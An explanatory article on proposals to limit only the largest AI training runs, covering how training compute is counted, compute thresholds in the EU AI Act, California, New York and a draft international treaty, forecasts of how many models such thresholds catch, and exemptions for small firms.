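# Limits on the largest AI training runs that spare existing models and everyday use

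## What a limit on training runs restricts and what it leaves alone

A narrow training limit restricts only the largest training runs in artificial intelligence (AI). A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how the model behaves. Supporters want to prevent a catastrophe, at the extreme human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. They also want hospitals, offices and small software firms to keep the AI they already use. Their proposals differ in how large a training run must be before it is restricted and in what they exempt: small firms, existing models, everyday use, or fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a task or style). Some would also expire on a set date.

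### How a model comes into being

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and performance gradually improves.

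The first and most general stage of training a language model is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run in unusual detail. Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre pre-trained a model on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 chips.

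Post-training is all training of the same model after pre-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training often takes much less computing than pre-training, but not always. To build the successor model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team trained the existing Apertus models further for about 2 million chip-hours. This used an estimated 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with roughly 5 for the original pre-training.

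Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Deployment means putting the model to use, either by customers or by the company that built it, so a company can deploy a model internally long before any release. Until about 2024, progress came mostly from larger models, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation) in initial training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference.

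### Counting the compute

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, single steps of arithmetic. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), shows where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, adding another 4. Some models use only part of their network for each token. For those, *Estimation*, the method behind the research group Epoch AI's database of models, counts only the active part.

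Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These are the dimensions of the larger Apertus model, for which Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24. The rule of thumb gives a figure about 7 percent lower, which is about the error one would expect because it leaves out the attention step (in which the model relates the words of a text to one another). Legal thresholds tend to be set at round powers of ten, so an error of this size will rarely change whether a training run crosses one.

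Another way to measure a training run is to count the chips it uses and how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, the example run would take about 33,000 chip-weeks. According to Epoch AI, large runs reach only 30 to 50 percent of rated speed. At 40 percent, the run would take about 20 weeks on 4,096 of these chips. A regulator can thus estimate a run's size before it starts, and the data centre's owner can check the figure afterwards without seeing the model.

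A single ordinary use of a model falls far below a training threshold. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes around 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run did.

Reinforcement learning slightly blurs the line between training and inference, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter per token for the forward pass that generates the attempts, 2 for another that compares them with a reference model, and the usual 6 for the learning itself. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference done inside a training run, and it accounts for a fifth of the total of roughly 10.

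### Training, release, use and infrastructure

Governments and companies can intervene at several points in this chain, and the choice determines who feels the rule.

A limit on training prevents a new model from being created. Anthropic, a leading AI company, recently imposed a temporary limit on itself. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. A delay like this does not remove any existing model from use.

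A limit on release lets a developer finish a model but not offer it to the public. In March 2023 the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models, a request mentioned in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). If the commission had agreed, OpenAI could still have trained those models and run them in-house.

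A limit on use affects people who already have access to a model. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes that governments hold regular drills in which they have OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes, to make sure they could cut off access in an emergency.

Finally, a government can limit infrastructure by restricting the building of data centres or the sale of chips. The same paper suggests export controls on advanced chips for states that refuse to join an international regime. These controls affect much more than training, because a country without the chips can neither train models nor run them. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about reporting rules for large computing clusters, whose machines can do both.

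The categories overlap in practice, because inspectors enforcing a limit on training need some idea of where the chips are and what they are being used for. But tracking chips is a lighter measure than rationing them, and a training limit can rely on tracking and still be narrow.

### From the pause letter to a treaty draft

The idea of restricting only the largest AI training runs reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has since drawn more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Researchers were to spend the pause making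 existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The letter also states, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", a disclaimer that later proposals have repeated in various forms.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute clarified the scope of the pause in its answers to critics. The pause would not affect systems already on the market, and it concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train anything larger. Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify.

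Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, drafted a full treaty with two compute thresholds in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). States would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to follow safety regulations such as outside audits and risk assessments. Below the lower threshold, the treaty would mostly leave developers alone. By the rule of thumb, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10^21 FLOP after about 170 billion tokens. The Apertus run, a project of public institutions, used more than six times the compute of the upper threshold.

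In the companion paper, Miotti presents the cap as a narrow one that would restrict "the very few dangerous AI systems" and leave the rest of the field largely unhindered. The treaty text is broader. Its second article has states prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the line as well as their development, and a separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of how much compute went into it. A later draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the figure of 10^24 FLOP for new training but preserves access to current AI applications, which is closer to the aim of the pause letter.

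### The argument in four premises

Reduced to its steps, the case for a narrow training limit runs as follows.

1. The catastrophic danger arises when someone trains a more capable model.
2. Such training needs so much compute that it involves only a few runs and a few firms.
3. What the limit exempts cannot reach the same danger by itself.
4. Most of AI's economic value lies in what the limit exempts.

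Therefore a limit on the largest training runs can avert catastrophe at small economic cost.

A limit on training runs restricts compute, a less direct target than dangerous abilities, because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. By then it may be impossible to contain, as researchers argue in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed in existing ones. Compute can serve as a proxy for ability because a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and smaller errors tend to accompany greater ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes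 compute thresholds as simple and clean but imprecise, a way to pre-select models for closer attention. A ban relies more heavily on the proxy, because a developer who may not train a model cannot show that it would have been harmless.

The main argument for the second premise is cost. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Miotti observed in 2023 that only a few data centres were powerful enough for the work. Training runs that use more compute generally cost more, so a high compute threshold spares smaller developers without a separate test of their size. How many runs the threshold covers depends on where it is set and how fast the price of compute falls.

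The words "by itself" matter in the third premise. A small model that becomes dangerous only after copying a forbidden large one is not a counterexample, provided the limit actually prevented the large one. An existing model that fine-tuning or heavy inference could make just as dangerous would be a counterexample. Miotti supports the premise by pointing out that most applied researchers, such as those working on cancer detection or trading algorithms, have no interest in scaling. But the premise is about what people working below the limit could do, not what they are trying to do. Miotti's own treaty draft provides for yearly reviews of the threshold, on the expectation that better algorithms and prompting techniques will make dangerous systems possible with less and less compute.

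Fourth, "economic value" can mean the value of AI as people use it now, or it can include what future, larger models would have brought. In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute relies on the first meaning when it looks forward to a long "AI summer" in which society reaps the rewards of existing systems. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial future abilities among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

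The claim that the limit would keep people safe depends mainly on the first and third premises, and the claim that it would impose little burden depends mainly on the second and fourth. The two claims are less independent than they look. If an exempted activity turns out to be dangerous, regulators can keep the exemption, which keeps the burden low but no longer protects people, or they can remove it and restrict part of the everyday economy that the limit was supposed to spare.

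### Why states care about a narrow scope

A training limit in one country does little if developers elsewhere carry on, so its supporters usually propose a treaty that would require governments to give up some control. Under Miotti's draft, states would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, accept a procedure for verifying those reports, and negotiate terms for independent investigators to work inside their borders. A government that guards its control over its economy will ask how far such powers could spread, because if they covered all AI, they would reach into banking, medicine, the civil service and the army.

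Supporters of a limit on training runs can defend it mainly by pointing to its narrow scope. The draft treaty lets states make any rules they like, or none, below both thresholds, and add their own rules between the two as long as these do not conflict with the treaty. Miotti argues that authorities could monitor the hardware used for advanced AI without troubling people who own consumer hardware, because the two differ substantially. However, Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that the United States would cede its technological lead.

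Scope also affects whether a treaty lasts. Miotti's draft allows any state to withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Some government will decide this sooner if the rules hold back more of its country's economy.

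## Compute thresholds and tiers: how many training runs are caught

The second premise is that dangerous training involves only a few runs and a few firms. Whether that is true depends partly on where the threshold is set and partly on what developers must do after crossing it. Drafters of laws and treaties often set several thresholds, or tiers, with heavier duties at higher levels of compute.

The number of training runs a rule covers means little unless one also knows what duty it imposes. The duties fall into five tiers. In the lowest, developers owe the authorities nothing. The second is notification, where developers report a large run and keep documents about it. The third is evaluation, where the developer or an outsider tests the model for dangerous abilities. The fourth is approval, where the developer must wait for an official to agree before continuing. The fifth is prohibition.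 A notification rule can cover hundreds of runs a year without burdening anyone much, whereas a prohibition that covers twenty may change the direction of an industry.

### Thresholds that bring duties

The European Union's AI Act applies at the lower compute tiers. The European Commission's guidelines classify a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with 1 billion parameters and a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens, more than Apertus had for its 70 billion parameters, so most models that cross this threshold will have more parameters.

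The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and carries "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the run meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers must also test the model (including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They may argue that their model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as carrying systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules with fines, but crossing either threshold does not make a training run illegal.

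California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also imposes publication and reporting duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that some of these duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue.

Different rules would treat a training run the size of Apertus, which used 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, very differently. In the EU, a run of that size brings duties about copyright and training data. It is far below California's threshold, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban it.

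### Compute as a first filter

The EU and California use compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) summarises Heim and Koessler's position that compute is an effective initial filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with ability and risk, and officials can measure it more easily than a model's other ingredients.

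Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, criticized the practice the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker concluded that thresholds as governments then wrote them were likely to fail.

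A later model, DeepSeek-R1, is a good example of Hooker's point. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of this Chinese model, which came close to the frontier in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU's upper threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's, so a regulator relying on compute alone would have missed it. The EU can designate smaller models to catch such cases, and providers can argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt. Lawmakers have mostly kept compute as the initial test and added others, which is closer to Heim and Koessler's advice than to abandoning the measure.

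Hooker's objection is stronger against a prohibition, though, because a model that nobody was allowed to train can't later be tested and found safe. Anyone who designs a prohibition and fears catastrophe will therefore set the threshold low, so that mistakes block harmless models rather than allow dangerous ones.

### A ceiling below models already in use

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP alone, put those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and prohibit anything larger.

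According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a developer planning a training run in the middle tier would report its code, data and estimated compute to an international technical body. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run. The body would then monitor the training, and could request copies of the model at intermediate points or pause the run if it saw cause for alarm. Inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved training methods. The body could authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes. Post-training would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

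These are not large runs by current standards. Based on the chip speeds in the previous section, sixteen Nvidia A100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about eight weeks, so a university laboratory could reach the monitored tier. About 1,000 of the same chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 weeks. Kumar and Manning's historical data include 19 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

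Such a ceiling is hard to describe as a limit on a few runs. It would spare existing models but stop companies, universities and public institutes from training new ones at a size many of them have already reached.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They also expect algorithms and data to improve by the time any treaty takes effect, so that a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today.

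Their other argument is that governments need to restrict training broadly in order to leave everyday use alone. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well, and those controls would be more invasive. This argument is good if dangerous models are close. But a broad restriction keeps the burden on users small by giving up part of the second premise, because it falls on many developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

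### How fast the number grows

A higher ceiling would catch fewer runs, at least at first. Kumar and Manning, of the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated in April 2025 how quickly the number caught would rise. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, leaving out 2024 because models are added some months after release.

Their method starts from the total supply of compute and works down to individual models. They first project how much compute the world will spend on AI. Historical data pointed to growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip production and spending gave 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1 times a year.

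Next they assign 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, following a pattern that had been fairly steady since 2017. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They run the simulation 1,000 times, varying their assumptions about growth, this pattern and the share of a year's training compute that the largest run uses.

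The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last row counts only new models in each year.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
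| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

On these figures, raising a fixed threshold tenfold delays growth in the number of models it catches by about two years. The forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028. Similarly, it is 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

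Kumar and Manning checked their forecasting method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90 percent interval. But they had fitted the model to those same years, which weakens the test. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI counted 24, but here they had fixed the size of the largest model to match the record.

By mid-April 2025 Epoch AI's count had reached 30, with two models above 10^26 FLOP. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have been about 55 at the end of 2025 and would be about 90 at the end of 2026, somewhat above the medians of 45 and 77 but well within the intervals. Two months is a short period from which to project a trend, however. Firm figures for 2026 are scarce because developers often keep their training compute secret. Scher and colleagues had confident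 estimates for only some of the models they plotted.

The true number of runs is probably higher than the forecast. Epoch AI's database leaves out models that are neither prominent nor expensive, although this matters little near the frontier. More importantly, Kumar and Manning count only models that developers release, while a training limit would also apply to models that a company keeps for itself or abandons. However, their totals include models that a particular government may never regulate, such as Chinese models not offered in Europe.

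The "few firms" half of the premise holds up better than the "few runs" half, because one company can release several large models in a year. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it uses 5 percent, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning expect the number of developers training the largest models to grow, and they built this into the forecast.

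As the number of models grows, the middle tiers come under the most strain, because someone has to evaluate each model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a US framework built around a mandatory federal evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The requirement would bind developers only as far as the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, an agency covering models above 10^26 FLOP would see roughly 23 new ones in 2027 and 34 in 2028.

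### Thresholds tied to the largest run

One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and applies duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Such a rule would cover about 15 models a year, with no clear upward trend (last row of the table). Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's compute would reduce the number to six to eight a year.

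This is attractive for an agency with a fixed staff, but the level at which duties begin rises as the largest runs grow. Training compute for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at 4.5-fold growth a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would climb about ninetyfold in three years. A model that needed evaluation in the first year would need none in the fourth. Kumar and Manning say that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The relative view has some merit, since nobody has had time to study what the newest models can do, but a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe could still do so after a larger one appears.

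A relative threshold makes even less sense for a prohibition. If all developers obey, the largest run stays the same size, so the threshold is in effect a fixed ceiling. If one developer breaks the rule, the largest run grows and the ceiling rises for everyone else. Relative thresholds suit notification and evaluation requirements, but a government that wants to prevent models from reaching a certain level of ability needs a ceiling that stays fixed or falls.

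### Algorithmic progress and the restriction of research

The reason it may have to fall is algorithmic progress, improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given ability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given ability drops to a third each year. A run in some future year is then worth more than the same run today:

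equivalent compute at today's efficiency = actual compute × 3^(years from now)

After four years, a run at the 10^24 ceiling would be worth

10^24 × 3^4 = 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is eight times the EU's present threshold for systemic risk. To keep the permitted ability where it is, regulators would instead have to divide the ceiling by 81. That would bring it down to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, almost to the level at which monitoring begins in the draft agreement.

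At this rate the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over two years, so a regulator who wants to hold the permitted ability constant has to lower the threshold tenfold in that time. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that covering a constant number of models requires raising the threshold tenfold about every two years, so a single threshold cannot do both for long.

The hardware that inspectors need to watch also shrinks over time. The draft agreement covers clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. If the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks to a third of its size every year, it will be equivalent to a single home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor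 consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to close to two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps because they could come with little warning. The team also worries about approaches other than deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) that might need far less compute from the start.

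MIRI concludes that a limit on training runs cannot work for long by itself, so its proposed agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient AI chips and the methods for making them, training spread over many separate sites, and techniques that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to develop, among other areas. The agreement's technical body could review a project or prohibit it. MIRI cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment someone produced it. The agreement expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

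With this addition, the agreement restricts more than the largest training runs. A researcher who has never trained a large model could break it by working out how to train one cheaply. The restriction would also affect people whom a training limit was supposed to spare, because efficient chips also make existing models cheaper to run. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea". But they argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and that damage outside AI could be negligible even if the rule has to be "somewhat broad within AI".

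Supporters of a training limit without research controls can argue that progress might be slower under a ceiling. The threefold annual rate comes from years in which developers could test their ideas in ever larger runs, and some methods show their benefits only at scale. But it would be surprising if progress stopped, and even at half the usual pace (on a logarithmic scale), a 10^24 run would after four years match what a run nine times larger achieves today. Without research controls, supporters of a ceiling can either lower it over time and catch more runs, or leave it alone and accept that it protects less each year.

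### Three proposals in the US Congress

American legislators have so far kept mainly to the middle of the range of options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public record. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when deploying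 it, and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Notification requires everyone to agree on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a similar question about cyberattacks on infrastructure remains unsettled four years after Congress passed a reporting law.

In the July version, evaluation begins at a higher threshold, and the tiers depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. Large developers would publish a safety framework and be independently audited every year. The very largest would also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk controls continuously. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

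The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. Suspension is the strictest measure, but it applies to one model at a time and only after someone has found evidence of danger. A training limit, by contrast, is meant to act before such evidence can exist.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December) goes further on approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need permission before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration has not published its framework, and it is unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so nobody outside the administration can say how many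 training runs now lead to an American approval decision. Approval before release also comes too late to stop the training itself.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Their November outline included safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe a later draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. The draft would also require models to meet federal safety standards and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release.

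One clause comes close to a training limit. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to impose limits on how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so the agency could presumably cap it without a new law. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would fall about fivefold over those 18 months.

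The proposals also differ in how a threshold may change later. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the new regulator could raise the compute threshold by rule to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. The summary mentions no power to lower it. In MIRI's draft, the technical body could update its thresholds after testing new models, but the United States or China could veto the changes. The body's director could also make emergency changes for up to thirty days. The European Commission must adjust its threshold when technology requires it, and Kumar and Manning note that this threshold may go up or down.

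The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold may cover more than "the handful of companies" at the top that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focuses on (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 two years later, and any developer who trains one would owe at least the basic duties. The two financial tests, which depend on the size of the company rather than the size of the run, limit the heavier duties to a handful of companies.

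## Exempting small firms

A high compute threshold already exempts most small developers, but lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois looked for a financial test to protect them further. A training-cost test exempts inexpensive runs by companies of any size, while a revenue test exempts companies with low sales, whatever they train. Some scholars would stop using individual models as the trigger and instead regulate any company that spends enough on AI research.

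### From training cost to revenue

California's legislature first tried to exempt small firms by training cost. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud compute prices at the start of training. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that a state agency could later have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added the cost condition to answer critics who expected falling compute prices to bring increasing numbers of developers over the compute threshold.

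An Nvidia A100 chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 220 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a run of that size would cost more than $100 million only if an hour on the chip cost more than about 45 cents. Below that price, the law would not cover the run, even though the model would be just as capable. A cost test therefore raises the effective compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

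The first signed version of New York's RAISE Act also used training cost, defining a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Legislators then replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

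The three state laws now classify developers in the same way. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

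Developers below the revenue line still have some duties. The California statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires them to publish a short report on each new frontier model with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a model, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using their models internally.

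Illinois also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, starts this duty in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. New York requires large developers to share the running costs of the office that administers its law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large developers. A smaller frontier developer in New York has duties under the law but faces no fine under that clause for neglecting them.

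According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. For the same reason, they let companies below the threshold file a lighter report and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### The case for an exemption

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. A company has to write a framework, hire people who can assess risks and pay an auditor, however many customers it has. Suppose this comes to $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 percent. A uniform rule would therefore favour the companies that already lead the market.

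As part of their case for SB 1047, supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have few or no new duties under the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that officials with technical knowledge are scarce, so a regulator that covers fewer companies can watch the important ones more closely.

A related objection to AI regulation is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers to the rules of a self-regulatory organisation under a government supervisor. Critics expect industry to capture such bodies, and the proposal relies on the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency to prevent this.

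A size exemption prevents one form of capture, in which large companies use a rule to burden start-ups. But large companies may still shape the rules that apply to themselves, and smaller ones may lobby for a higher threshold. In California, the industry was divided over SB 53. The committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents.

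### Small firms and small models

The main argument against an exemption is that the danger comes from the model, whose ability to help someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

Governor Gavin Newsom had used a similar argument to veto SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. The two complaints fit together awkwardly, because a law that also covered small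 models would reach many more basic functions. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Supporters of rules for the largest runs reply that unknown abilities are likely to appear there first, because ability is strongly linked to training compute, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes. Governments can also roughly predict what a large run will produce and prepare for it, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Officials who watch the largest models can learn what to look for in smaller ones later. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer with a tenth of the compute is about two years behind, which gives officials some time to act.

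The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied differently to the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argues that if governments let developers build dangerous systems unsafely, governments will later have to restrict what people do with those systems. In his view, they have no way to enforce such restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

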